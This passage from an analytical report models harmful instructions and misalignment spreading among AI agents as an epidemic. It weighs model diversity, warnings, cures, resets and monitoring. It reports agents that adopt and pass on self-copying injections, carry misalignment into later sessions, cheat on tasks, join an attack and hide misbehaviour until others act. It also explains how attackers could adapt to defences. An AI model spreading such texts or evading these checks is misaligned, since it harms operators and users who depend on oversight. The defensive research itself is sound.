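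It cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Even if Windows worms could infect nothing else, the remaining 6% would have lowered R by only 6%. For an attack that works on only one family, R is proportional to that family's share of the population, so a few rare alternatives offer little protection.

The placement of the different systems also matters. *On Achieving Software Diversity for Improved Network Security Using Distributed Coloring Algorithms* (O'Donnell and Sethu, 2004) studied how to assign software so that an attack on one machine would be less likely to work on its neighbours. Suppose a text can infect only one of two equally common model families. Assigning the families at random halves R. If every connection instead joins agents from different families, R is zero, because an infected agent never meets another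 agent it can infect. A company could do this by running its supervisor agent on one family and the workers on another, if the workers communicate only through the supervisor. This arrangement is impossible on a message board that every agent reads.

The benefit shrinks if the text sometimes works on the other family. With R₁ = 3 and c = 0.3, R is 1.95 when the families are assigned at random and 1.64 when they alternate.

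Critics doubted that diversity was worth the effort. Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quoted one who argued that attackers would target the alternatives as soon as they became popular. This is a good reason to expect more kinds of attack, but each could still reach only part of the population.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) objected in more detail to the 2003 report, which he had co-written. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, updates and firewalls, and the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible targets. Running several systems also takes more expertise, and one system secured by experts may be safer than two maintained by less expert staff. Two or three alternatives provide far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties traditionally grown in South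 America, and each alternative gives attackers another way in.

Some diversity is possible within a single product. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to worms. Giving copies of the same model different personalities is probably too superficial to protect agents in a similar way. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave agents personalities such as a pirate or a zen master and found that the personalities didn't protect them from texts calling for harmful actions; the agent playing a pirate accepted the instructions in pirate language.

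### Smaller outbreaks, but more of them

Rich (2010), in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, wrote that diversity makes a single catastrophic failure less likely but adds places where something can fail. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on c and on the kind of harm.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents. For each model family it uses, there is a 10% chance each year that an attacker finds a text that works on that family and infects one agent with it. These chances are independent, R₁ is 3, and recovered agents are immune to the same text.

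| | One family | Four families, c = 0 | Four families, c = 0.3 | Four families, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one attack in a year | 10% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| R | 3 | 0.75 | 1.43 | 1.88 |
| Share infected in a large outbreak | 94% | No large outbreaks | 40% | 71% |
| Expected infections per year | 88 | 1.6 | 86 | 217 |

When c is zero, mixing makes attacks more than three times as likely but reduces the expected number of infections by 98%. At c = 0.3, the smaller outbreaks and the extra attacks almost cancel out. At c = 0.5, mixing more than doubles the expected number of infections, because an attacker could exploit any of the company's four families, and a text written for any one of them can spread to most of the agents.

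If one infected agent can do all the damage, for instance by publishing a customer database, mixing models raises the company's yearly risk from 10% to 34%, even when c is zero. The company would be better off running every agent that can read the database on the model it can secure best.

Mixing is more attractive when serious harm requires many infected agents. Suppose agents vote on changes to a program, and an attacker needs a majority to approve a malicious one. At c = 0.3, a large outbreak infects about 40% of the agents, too few for a majority, while an outbreak in a single family would infect 94%. Mixing therefore prevents this harm even though the expected number of infections hardly changes. At c = 0.5, an outbreak would again give the attacker a majority.

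If every family is equally likely to adopt a harmful strategy without an attacker, mixing doesn't change the expected number of seeds that arise this way, because the agents make the same number of decisions. Adding a family more prone to such lapses raises that number. If one of four families is ten times as prone to lapses as the others, the average rate is 3.25 times that of the other three. In the earlier example of a million decisions, the chance of at least one lapse would rise from 63% to 96%.

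### Do attacks cross between model families?

A worm that exploits a flaw in Windows usually can't infect Linux, so c is close to zero. An attack on AI agents may be written in ordinary language, which every model can read, so there is less reason to expect it to stay within one model family.

Papadopoulos and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to search for texts calling for an action, and found that these texts usually worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which is less resistant. But harmful ideologies that spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash did not spread among copies of Haiku. The value of c can therefore depend on the direction of spread, which a next-generation matrix can represent but the formula with a single c cannot.

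A model's developer did not reliably predict its resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts, even when one was already in its standing instructions. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Mixing Haiku with GPT-5.4 would therefore give little protection against these texts, and less than mixing Haiku with Sonnet, even though Haiku and Sonnet come from the same developer. Resistance also depended on the text. In the coding teams, GPT-5.4 was immune to the ideology of AI supremacy.

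These tests appear to have used one model per chain, so they show which models can keep a text spreading among their own copies, but not how often an infected Haiku agent would infect a GPT-5.4 agent. A model's rewrite of the text might be more or less persuasive to its own copies than to other models.

Wu and colleagues come closer to measuring adoption across families, because a Qwen model wrote the harmful histories that the other models inherited. The Qwen model itself did harm in 95% of cases. Dividing the other models' rates by that figure gives rough values for c of 0.89 for the DeepSeek model and 0.58 and 0.42 for the two GLM models. With four families and R₁ = 3, even the lowest value of c would leave R at about 1.7, still above 1.

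These ratios are only a rough guide. The Qwen model had weakened refusals, so an ordinary Qwen model would probably have a lower rate, which would raise the ratios. On the other hand, a message from another company's agent might be less convincing than an inherited history.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* provides less evidence about c, because each population used a single model and the researchers searched for a separate attack on each. But it does show that attacking several families might cost little. The searches that produced working attacks on all four models used about $323 in calls to those models, excluding the cost of the AI agent that ran the search. Using four families instead of one would therefore give an attacker more work, but not a prohibitive amount. The same attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro also worked inconsistently across the companies hosting the model, so q can vary even between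 copies of one model.

Running agents on different frameworks, the software that operates them, does not reliably stop the spread either. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reported attacks that crossed between frameworks in chains of three hops. But different frameworks can run the same model, so this does not show that the attacks crossed model families.

Researchers could measure the effect of mixing models directly by having infected agents from each model family send messages to uninfected agents from every family, then counting how many recipients adopt the text and pass it on. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) mixed models and reported somewhat weaker contagion than among copies of one model, but it studied the spread of a preference for certain ways of reasoning, not a harmful instruction.

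### Models that lean the same way

Mixing agents with strong opposing biases can also keep a population from settling on one opinion. In the model of De Marzo and colleagues, suppose the conformity β is 2, half the agents lean towards opinion A with a bias h of 0.5, and the other half lean equally strongly towards B. The only stable outcome is then an even split, in which 88% of each half support the opinion they lean towards. If the opposing biases are only 0.1, conformity outweighs them, and nearly all the agents can end up supporting the same opinion, either A or B.

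This protection requires model families that disagree strongly, and such families may be hard to find. De Marzo and colleagues compared the biases of nine models across their list of opinions and found positive correlations between most pairs. The correlations tended to be stronger between models in the same family, such as the two Gemma 3 models, than between models from different developers. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the general agreement to overlapping training data and similar alignment goals.

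These correlations are evidence of a common cause, but they do not show that a text that infects one model will infect another. They do mean that an operator who adds a second model family to oppose the first will often get more agents that lean the same way.

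## What keeps a population below the threshold?

A safeguard against simple contagion can reduce exposure (λ), make adoption less likely (q) or speed up recovery (γ). Because R = λq/γ, their effects multiply, so several partial measures can reduce R as much as one drastic measure. If R is 3, an operator could bring it below 1 by cutting the number of agents each infected session reaches by just over two thirds, or by cutting the contact rate, the transmission probability and the length of infections by 31% each.

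### How many agents need protection?

Suppose an operator picks a share v of the agents at random and protects them so well that they never become infected. An infected agent then wastes a share v of its contacts, and R falls to R(1 − v). This is below 1 when

v > 1 − 1/R

The right-hand side is the *herd-immunity* share, which is two thirds for R = 3. The other third of the agents are as easy to infect as before, but chains of infection among them die out.

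If the protection blocks only a fraction e of infections, R falls to R(1 − ev), and the required share becomes

v > (1 − 1/R)/e

If R = 3 and protection is 60% effective, 111% of agents would need it. Even protecting every agent would leave R at 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is still above the threshold of 1.

| R without protection | Share to protect, e = 100% | Share to protect, e = 80% | Share to protect, e = 60% |
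|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | Impossible |
| 10 | 90% | Impossible | Impossible |

Protection that leaves R above 1 can still make an outbreak smaller. In a well-mixed population with lasting immunity, lowering R from 3 to 1.2 reduces the share infected in a large outbreak from 94% to 31%.

Protection may also make an infected agent less likely to pass the infection on. If it blocks 60% of infections and halves the onward spread from the rest, its overall effectiveness is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. Repeated messages make protection less effective. Suppose a warning cuts the chance that one message infects an agent from 20% to 8%, a reduction of 60%. After five independent messages from the same sender, the chance of infection is 67% without the warning and 34% with it, so the warning prevents only about half of the infections.

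### A short warning

The simplest protection anyone has tested is a warning paragraph in agents' system prompts. Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote one saying that some agents carried "mind viruses", ideas or goals that promote their own spread, and telling agents not to comply when someone asked them to do something and pass it on. Their first version, which they did not refine, stopped all four of their action texts from spreading.

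They then searched for texts that could get past the warning. The model that rewrote the texts could read the full conversations, including the refusals. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond one hop. A few agents carried out the requested action but refused to pass the text on, which also ended the chain.

Papadopoulos and colleagues think the warning works because it describes the explicit copying instructions that their texts needed to survive. They tested this only on Claude Haiku 4.5, and their search did not start from known jailbreaks. A text that made an agent ignore its system prompt might succeed despite the warning.

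The warning would probably do less against contagion that doesn't depend on such instructions. The OpenAI agents that joined the July 2026 attack did so mostly because other agents' posts looked useful. A warning this broad could also block legitimate messages such as "stop using the faulty file and tell the others", which is also a request to do something and pass it on.

Training can have a similar effect. The same search failed against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no such warning, even when the agents' standing instructions were empty. OpenAI's adversarial training has also produced self-copying injections for its models to learn to resist. Developers can adapt this kind of training to new attacks until they release the model, but attackers can keep searching afterwards, and the search against GPT-5.6 Luna showed that this can be cheap.

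### Reminding agents who they are

Trying to stop an agent from drifting by repeating its instructions can backfire. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had three agents at a time play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can gain by betraying the others. In each of five rounds, the agents chatted and then chose whether to cooperate. The team measured the agents' traits with yes-or-no questionnaires before and after each game.

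In the mixed groups, one agent had ordinary instructions, one had benevolent instructions and one was told to win by any means, including lying. The table shows how the ordinary agent's scores changed in the runs that used Llama 3.3 70B. The last two columns also come from mixed groups.

| Trait | All three ordinary | Mixed group | System prompt repeated | Prompt and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
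| Agreeableness | −17 points | −32 | −46 | −6 |
| Machiavellianism | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| Psychopathy | +17 | +35 | +46 | +1 |
| Belief that the ends justify the means | +10 | +31 | +37 | +20 |

The method in the last column is *steering with implicit traits*. Before the game, the team identified traits that the agent already showed strongly, such as kindness. On every turn, the team repeated the system prompt along with statements expressing those traits. Across the four models, this did better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 comparisons.

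The repeated prompt described the agent as "a competitive game player" and did not mention honesty or cooperation. Repeating it may have made the agent more competitive, so the result does not show that repeating a safety rule would backfire. The trait statements also came from the same question set that the team used to measure the traits, which may have made this method look better than it is.

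Some of the drift was not contagion. Llama's agreeableness fell by 17 points even when all three players had the same ordinary instructions, which suggests the game itself was a common cause. Chang and colleagues did not test whether an agent that had drifted would change others in later games, so the results are little help in estimating R. The malicious player had fixed instructions and did not try to defeat the steering. An attacker who knew which traits the operator was reinforcing could appeal to them, for instance by presenting a harmful request as a kindness.

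### Why a reset is not enough

A single round of resets removes infections but leaves R unchanged. Without immunity, an infection with R = 3 settles at two thirds of the population. If an operator resets 90% of the infected sessions at once, about 7% of the population is still infected, and the infection grows back to its old level.

Resetting and warning agents at the same time is more effective. The infected share in this example, 1 − 1/R, equals the herd-immunity share. If the warning gives complete protection, resetting and warning every infected agent would therefore bring the population exactly to the threshold. To get below it, the operator would also need to warn a few uninfected agents.

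Resets also miss whatever an infected session has already passed on. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models misaligned system prompts and tested whether the misalignment carried over into later sessions. It led to misaligned actions in 58% of runs, with rates ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some misalignment spread even when the prompt described only values and left the model to work out its own goal. The paper argues that auditing or disabling memory is not enough to stop the spread.

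### A cure that spreads

Recovery can also spread from agent to agent. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against the infectious image that Gu and colleagues spread through simulated agents. Only a few agents run the defence. When one of them detects that it has produced harmful output, it creates a "cure", a harmless altered image that agents choose over the harmful one. Other agents then pass the cure along in their ordinary conversations.

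Let ε be the chance that a cured agent cures an infected one when it shares an image, and η the chance that an infected agent reinfects a cured one. Once every agent is either infected or cured, the infected share i changes in each round by

½(η − ε)i(1 − i)

The infection disappears if ε is greater than η, but this can take a while. With ε = 0.5 and η = 0.3, the infected share takes about 44 rounds to fall from 90% to 10%. The cure also can't start to spread until the harmful image reaches a defended agent.

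*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposed checking each agent before it talks to others. The agent simulates several conversations in private, playing a different character in each. A healthy agent tends to choose different images for different characters, while an infected one keeps choosing the harmful image. If both the images and the text vary too little, the defence searches for the harmful image and deletes it.

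They compared the two defences in populations of 128 agents over 64 rounds. These are the results for one strength of attack on two models:

| Model | Defence | Ever infected | Highest share infected at once | Infected in round 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Cowpox | 95% | 41% | 7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Private simulation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL2-8B | None | 100% | 92% | 88% |
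| InternVL2-8B | Cowpox | 100% | 74% | 53% |
| InternVL2-8B | Private simulation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With private simulation, the infection reached at most 5.5% of agents across all the attacks tested. The formula for R suggests a reason. In the worst case measured, a check caught 88% of infected agents. If each check is independent and comes before the agent talks to anyone, an infection lasts about 0.13 rounds on average. In the original simulation it could last about 20 rounds, so R would fall from as much as 10 to less than 0.1.

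The comparison gives private simulation an advantage in one respect, because every agent runs it, while Cowpox needs only a few defended agents. Private simulation also took twice as long to run with four characters as with one. Its check wrongly flagged about 6–7% of healthy agents, so a healthy agent checked in every round could expect about four false alarms in 64 rounds. In a separate test, the clean-up deleted 98% of harmful images but also 19% of harmless ones.

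Attackers could adapt to both defences. Ma and colleagues point out that Cowpox would fail against an image that agents choose over the cure, which would reverse the inequality between ε and η. They argue that their own method is harder to evade because an infectious image has to make agents repeat themselves, but they did not test this against an adaptive attack. An image that evaded the check once would probably evade it again in the next round, and the calculation above would no longer hold.

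### When corrections arrive late

A slow check gives an infected agent more time to infect others. Late corrections can also cause a different problem when they are strong. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, modelled agents whose beliefs are numbers that can be too high or too low. In a simplified case, an error x changes according to

x(t + 1) = x(t) − βx(t − δ)

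where β is the strength of the correction and δ is its delay in rounds. Suppose the error is 1, β is 0.8 and each correction responds to the error two rounds earlier. The error falls to 0.2 and then −0.6, but the corrections keep pushing it down because they still respond to the old, positive values. It reaches −1.56, swings back to 2.15, and the swings go on growing.

The error shrinks to zero only if the correction strength β is less than 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)), where δ is the delay in rounds. This limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two and 0.28 for five, so a slower verifier must make weaker corrections.

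It is unclear how often delayed corrections cause overshooting among real AI agents. In one experiment, Itkin had software calculate corrections to numerical estimates and told the agents to follow them. When the corrections were delayed by five rounds, the estimates overshot in both directions in 58–100% of runs, depending on the language model, compared with at most 4% without a delay. However, the agents were told to follow the same correction rule that the theory assumes. In a more natural test, with 400 factual questions and a language model as the verifier, it was unclear whether delay made the agents' errors more or less variable, largely because agents often declined to answer.

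The model also fits opinions and estimates better than infections. An estimate can overshoot the truth, but a session can't be less than uninfected.

### Protecting hubs

The herd-immunity formula assumes that the operator protects agents at random. On an uneven network, the operator needs to protect far fewer agents if it chooses the hubs, because a hub is more likely to catch the infection and can pass it to more agents.

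Suppose 90% of agents in a large, randomly wired network have four connections and the other 10%, the hubs, have 40. An agent with k connections contributes to κ in proportion to k(k − 1), which is 12 for an ordinary agent and 1,560 for a hub, so the hubs account for 94% of κ. If R is 3, random protection has to cover 67% of all agents to bring the population down to the threshold. Protecting 71% of the hubs, or about 7% of all agents, would have the same effect.

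An operator without a map of the network can still find hubs. In this example, following a random connection leads to a hub 53% of the time. The operator could therefore pick agents at random and, for each one, protect one of the agents it is connected to.

Hubs matter less when agents read only a fixed number of messages, because their advantage largely cancels out, as shown earlier. An agent whose output everyone reads is still worth protecting. On the message board with a summariser, protecting the summariser removes the 1.1 infections that its summary adds and leaves R at 0.6.

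Choosing the agents with the most connections can also be a poor way to place agents that correct errors. Itkin compared ways of placing eight correctors among 15 agents in three tightly connected groups, measuring how far random disturbances push the agents from the truth. This measure fell from 9.1 to 2.5 with random placement, but only to 2.9 when the most connected agents were chosen first. A method that recalculated the best position after each choice lowered it to 2.3. The most connected agents in this network are next to each other on the links between groups, so correctors there may partly duplicate each other's work. All 15 agents had nearly the same number of connections, so the example is weak evidence about networks with large hubs.

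### The cost of less contact

Blocking messages at random lowers R, but it blocks useful messages at the same rate. At R = 3, an operator would have to block more than two thirds of all messages to bring R below 1. A filter that catches 70% of infectious messages and only 5% of harmless ones would lower R to 0.9. But if only one message in 1,000 is infectious, the filter would block about 70 harmless messages for each infectious one it catches.

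Stronger controls and monitoring reduce harmful behaviour, but they also make agents work together less efficiently and perform worse at their tasks. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls this trade-off a "multi-agent security tax". The term comes from a 2025 paper by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who studied malicious instructions spreading among agents in a simulated chemical plant.

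Reducing contact can even make an outbreak possible if agents respond to the share of their neighbours that have adopted a behaviour. In the earlier example of Watts's model, cutting the average number of connections from eight to four raises R from 0.34 to 1.73, because a single infected neighbour then has more influence.

### Links also carry corrections

Isolating agents also stops them from correcting each other. In many of the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a warned agent resisted the infection and persuaded the infected agent to remove the harmful text from its own instruction file. One agent that removed the text also added a note telling itself not to follow instructions in that file blindly.

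Suppose a share v of the agents are warned and never become infected, and each meeting with a warned agent cures an infected one with probability c. An infected agent would otherwise meet d agents before it recovered. Then

R = dq(1 − v)/(1 + dcv)

The top of the fraction is the number of new infections, as in ordinary herd immunity. The bottom accounts for infections ending sooner when infected agents meet warned ones. With d = 50, q = 0.2 and half the agents warned, R is 5 if warned agents only protect themselves. If they also cure infected agents 30% of the time, R is 0.59.

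As d grows, R approaches q(1 − v)/(cv), which is below 1 whenever v exceeds q/(q + c). In the example, once 40% of agents are warned, a large outbreak can't start no matter how much contact agents have. Without cures, the share of agents that needs protection approaches 100% as contact increases. More contact therefore has a limited effect if infected agents also meet enough agents that can correct them.

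For corrections to keep a population below the threshold, they must be persuasive, and agents must be able to tell real ones from false ones. An agent that rewrites its instructions whenever another agent calls it infected would be easy to attack with a false correction. Operators could reduce this risk by giving trusted correctors a separate channel that ordinary agents can't write to.

A cure can also have side effects. In Ma and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, Cowpox made agents choose the same images repeatedly. By round 64, the variety of images agents had used was 42% of that in a healthy population, compared with 27% under attack without a defence.

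### When the majority has already tipped

In simple contagion, lowering q far enough brings R below 1, so even a widespread outbreak shrinks until it ends. This doesn't work the same way when agents follow a majority. Blocking the committed agents that tipped a group has no effect once the ordinary agents are maintaining the new position among themselves. A warning about self-copying messages doesn't help either, because a tally of opinions contains no request to copy it.

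Making the agents less conformist can help, but only if the change is large enough. In the earlier example from De Marzo and colleagues' model, the conformity β is 2 and the agents have a slight bias of 0.1 towards opinion A, but the group is stuck on B. The group returns to A only when β falls below about 1.37, so lowering it to 1.5 would not be enough.

Protected agents also have to make their position visible. An agent that privately rejects the majority's position but says nothing doesn't change what the others see, so committed agents could bring the group back to A only by supporting it openly.

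Hiding the tally for one round might take less effort. If agents that see no tally answer as they would when the tally is evenly split, about 60% of them will choose A. That is well above the 40% at which the group starts to move towards A, so the operator could then show the tally again and conformity would move the group further towards A. This only works if the agents lean towards the safe side on their own, because if they lean towards the harmful side, hiding the tally would leave the group there.

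## Can the distance from the threshold be known in advance?

A test of a single agent can estimate the transmission probability q, but not R, which also depends on the deployment. If a model adopts a harmful text 10% of the time, R is 0.5 in a company where an infected session reaches 5 others before a reset, and 2 in a company where it reaches 20. Each company would therefore have to measure its own traffic.

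### What an operator would have to log

With complete records, an operator could simply count how many agents each infected session infects. A list of the sessions that misbehaved is not enough for this. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) models the spread of a false claim as separate steps: exposure, adoption, rejection before the claim is passed on, later correction, and whether the correction lasts. Measuring similar steps for a harmful strategy would take roughly these records:

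| Quantity | What to record |
|---|---|
| Contact | Which session read which text, when, and which session wrote it |
| Transmission probability | What each reader did next, including readers that ignored the text |
| Recovery | When each infected session returned to normal, whether it relapsed, and how long its files stayed readable |
| Seeds | Which infected sessions had read nothing harmful beforehand |

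In shared code, event logs can show when agents opened, updated and closed their changes. But Russo notes that a local test run can also expose an agent to a fault, and recording those runs may take extra software. A channel may also exist without appearing in the records. For example, a version history would not have shown that OpenAI's agents had turned a package service into a message board.

An operator with a good estimate of q could multiply it by κ, the mean excess degree of the changes currently open, to get a running estimate of R. Russo suggests basing a rule for admitting new changes on this estimate. If q is 5%, for example, the operator would keep κ below 20.

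### What small outbreaks reveal

Past outbreaks offer a shortcut. Below the threshold, the average outbreak has n = 1/(1 − R) cases, so

R = 1 − 1/n

An operator can estimate R from the average size of an outbreak, without knowing which agent infected which. If outbreaks average four cases, the estimate is 0.75. Ten such outbreaks would contain 40 infected agents, of which ten were seeds and 30 caught the infection from another agent. The 40 agents therefore caused 30 infections, or 0.75 each.

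Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, tested whether cluster sizes alone are enough to estimate R, using monkeypox cases from the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s. Cluster sizes alone gave an R of 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.42, and detailed contact tracing gave the same estimate and interval. Tracing mainly helped to measure how unevenly people transmitted the disease.

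That unevenness makes the estimate less precise. With ten clusters and 40 cases, the margin of error is about ±0.27 if infections follow a Poisson distribution, and about ±0.47 if they are as uneven as in the monkeypox data. With the wider margin, an estimate of 0.75 is compatible with an R well above 1. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found that assuming too little superspreading led to false reports of a change in R in about 11–16% of simulated comparisons, instead of the intended 5%. The same assumption also causes false alarms when an operator treats any unusually large cluster as a sign that R has risen.

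A more basic problem is that the formula assumes R is below 1, which is what the operator wants to find out. At R = 1.2 with Poisson transmission, 69% of seeds fail to start a large outbreak, and the small outbreaks they cause average 5.7 cases. Applying the formula to that average gives an R of 0.82. Three seeds in a row would fail about a third of the time, so an operator who has seen three outbreaks, all small, could easily be in this position. Ten in a row would fail only 2% of the time, so ten small outbreaks would be much better evidence that R is below 1, although strong superspreading would make such a run far more likely even at R = 1.2.

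### Missing cases and unfinished outbreaks

Incomplete records can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose ten seeds produce five clusters of one case and five clusters of seven, so the true average cluster size is four.

| What the records show | Average cluster | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | 4 | 0.75 |
| No single-case clusters | 7 | 0.86 |
| Each large cluster split into two groups of three, because a case in the middle is missing | 2.3 | 0.57 |
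| Clusters merged in pairs, because their seeds appeared close together | 8 | 0.88 |

The mistake in the second row is likely because one misbehaving session attracts less attention than seven. An operator can make it worse by checking the contacts of every infected session it finds, since this records large clusters more completely than small ones. *Characterizing tuberculosis transmission dynamics in high-burden urban and rural settings* tests for this bias, as well as for missed cases, clusters that investigators cannot tell apart, and ongoing outbreaks.

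Treating an unfinished outbreak as complete underestimates R. At R = 0.8, an outbreak eventually reaches five cases on average, but only 2.44 by the third generation. Taking 2.44 as the final size would give an R of 0.59. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* adjusts the probability of each cluster size for the date counting stopped. This adjustment would be harder with agents, because a file can infect a new reader long after an outbreak seems to have ended.

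Epidemiologists can also correct for missing cases if they know roughly what share of cases they record. *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity* builds that share into its model of cluster sizes. *Measuring the unknown* estimates the share from the proportion of cases whose infector is known. If investigators can find the infector for only 60% of the agents that caught the infection from another agent, they have probably recorded about 60% of infected agents. The method works better in outbreaks with more than 100 investigated cases, so it is of little help to an operator trying to prevent an outbreak.

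R can also be estimated without tracing whole clusters. Below the threshold, a share 1 − R of all cases are seeds. An operator could therefore pick infected sessions at random and check whether each had caught the behaviour from another agent. If 15 of 20 had, R would be about 0.75. *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses* uses a related method for swine flu, based on whether the first case detected in each cluster caught the virus from animals. With agents, the difficulty is deciding which cases are seeds.

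### Contagion or similarity?

All these estimates assume that investigators can tell an agent that caught a behaviour from one that would have shown it anyway. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that observation alone usually can't distinguish the two. If Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian follows, Ian may be copying Joey. But they may also have become friends because both like taking risks, which is an example of homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to be connected. Or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing.

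The statistical problem arises when a hidden trait affects both who is connected and how they behave. If Joey jumps, that is evidence about his trait. Because he and Ian are friends, it is also evidence about Ian's trait, which helps to predict whether Ian jumps. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's later behaviour even if Joey does not influence him.

Suppose half of a company's agents have impossible tasks and cheat 40% of the time, while the rest cheat 2% of the time. Agents mostly read notes from others working on similar problems, so 90% of links join agents of the same kind. Even if no agent influences another, an agent whose neighbour has cheated will cheat 35% of the time, compared with 17% if the neighbour has not. An analyst who didn't know which tasks were impossible would probably mistake this pattern for contagion.

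Knowing who reads whom isn't enough to tell whether one agent influences another. Shalizi and Thomas showed that a pattern some researchers have taken as evidence of influence can arise without it. In their simulated network, nobody influenced anyone else, but when A named B as a friend and B didn't name A, B's behaviour still predicted A's better than the reverse. This happened because the people whom others named as friends differed systematically from those who named them.

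An analyst can measure contagion if they can observe either the traits that drive behaviour or the traits that drive connections. This is easier for operators than for sociologists, because operators often assign the tasks, prompts and channels themselves. They can also run experiments like the one proposed earlier, hiding a shared board from randomly chosen agents. Because the choice is random, an agent's hidden traits don't affect whether it can read the board.

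A sudden rise in failures as a company adds agents does not prove contagion either. Russo points out that human reviewers may have become overloaded and begun to miss faults. To distinguish between these explanations, a company could vary how many files its agents share while keeping the reviewers' workload the same. If overload is the cause, the rise should start at the same workload regardless of how many files the agents share.

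### A contagion measure that coin flips could match

Liu's *Contagion Networks* shows how easily a measurement can go wrong. It studied three agents, each with weights for five ways of reasoning, such as working step by step or citing evidence. In each round, one agent wrote two answers using different strategies, and another agent judged which was better. The program then raised the winning strategy's weight by 8% and cut the loser's by 4%. After 20 rounds, Liu measured how far the weights had moved and treated this as the judge's influence.

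Liu claimed in the first version of the abstract that contagion was three to five times weaker between copies of one model than between different models. That comparison relied on Liu's earlier study of a different set-up. In the new experiment, influence ranged from 0.12 to 0.19 between different models and from 0.14 to 0.30 between copies of the same model. These data do not support the claim that bias spreads more in mixed networks, and if anything they suggest that it spreads less.

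Liu also replaced the judges with coin flips. The average "influence" was 0.169 with coin flips and 0.149 with real judges from different models. A second comparison in the same paper gave 0.134 for coin flips and 0.202 for real judges. Neither difference was statistically significant, probably because the measure records how far the weights moved but not in which direction. The program changes the weights whoever wins, so random verdicts also move them.

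The paper's threshold has a separate problem. Liu put the influences in a matrix and treated a largest eigenvalue above 1 as a sign of self-sustaining spread. But the matrix also contained a 1 for each agent's influence on itself, so even tiny influences among all three agents would push the eigenvalue above 1. Without those entries, the largest eigenvalue was 0.39 for copies of one model and 0.30 for the mixed group. Liu acknowledges the problem and recommends leaving the entries out in future.

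Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, then audited these and other claims. Liu lists as unverified the claim that the eigenvalue predicts how strongly agents influence each other, and attributes another apparent effect, based on five repetitions, to noise. In a simulation, agents given images had seemed to drift 1.40 times as far from neutral answers as isolated agents given text, but the simulator contained a module that altered only the image agents' answers. When Liu switched it off and kept the same random seeds, the figure fell to 0.87. For any simulated contagion, Liu recommends finding the part of the program that could produce the effect by design, disabling it and measuring again.

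The audit presents a result of 1.72 for GPT-4o-mini agents with real images as its first positive finding on a real model, but this result may not show contagion. The baseline was again isolated agents reading text. In the simulation, image agents scored about 1.5 even when they could not communicate, so a high score does not require contact. To show contagion, Liu would need to compare communicating agents with isolated agents that saw the same images.

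### The transmission probability can change

Even an accurate estimate of R can go out of date. Russo treats a fixed q as a simplification, because agents respond to what they have already seen and can put a channel to new uses. In the earlier message-board example, each post has 20 readers, q is 3% and R is 0.6. If an agent rewrites a vague suggestion as a ready-to-run script and q rises to 6%, R becomes 1.2. A map of who reads whom would not show the change. A new channel could also double R by doubling the number of readers, and the operator's map might not show that either.

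A population below the threshold can therefore still have a large outbreak. Suppose R is 0.8 and each infected agent has a 1% chance of producing a version of the text with an R of 2. The first version infects five agents on average, so it has several opportunities to change, and the chance that a seed eventually leads to a large outbreak is about 4%. At R = 0.95, small outbreaks are longer and the chance is about 8%. Reducing R further below 1 is worthwhile partly because the text then has fewer opportunities to change.

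For complex contagion, q also depends on how many others have already adopted the behaviour. Small outbreaks show how agents react to one or two infected neighbours, but not how they would react if a fifth of the population were infected. An operator could therefore measure a low R correctly without learning anything about the critical mass.

### Hidden willingness to misbehave

A population might also contain agents that are willing to misbehave but hold back until others do so openly. In 1989, the economist Timur Kuran made this argument about political revolutions. People who dislike a government may pretend to support it while opposition seems dangerous. Each has a threshold, as in Granovetter's crowd, so a small protest can set off a cascade. The government sees almost no opposition until shortly before it falls.

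Suppose 15 out of 100 agents are willing to misbehave, and their thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 15. If one of the other agents misbehaves by accident, all 15 follow, one after another. In a second population, the thresholds run from 2 to 16, and if the same accident happens there, no agent follows. Before the accident, a monitor would have recorded no misbehaviour in either population. In the first population, open misbehaviour spreads, but the number of agents willing to misbehave never changes.

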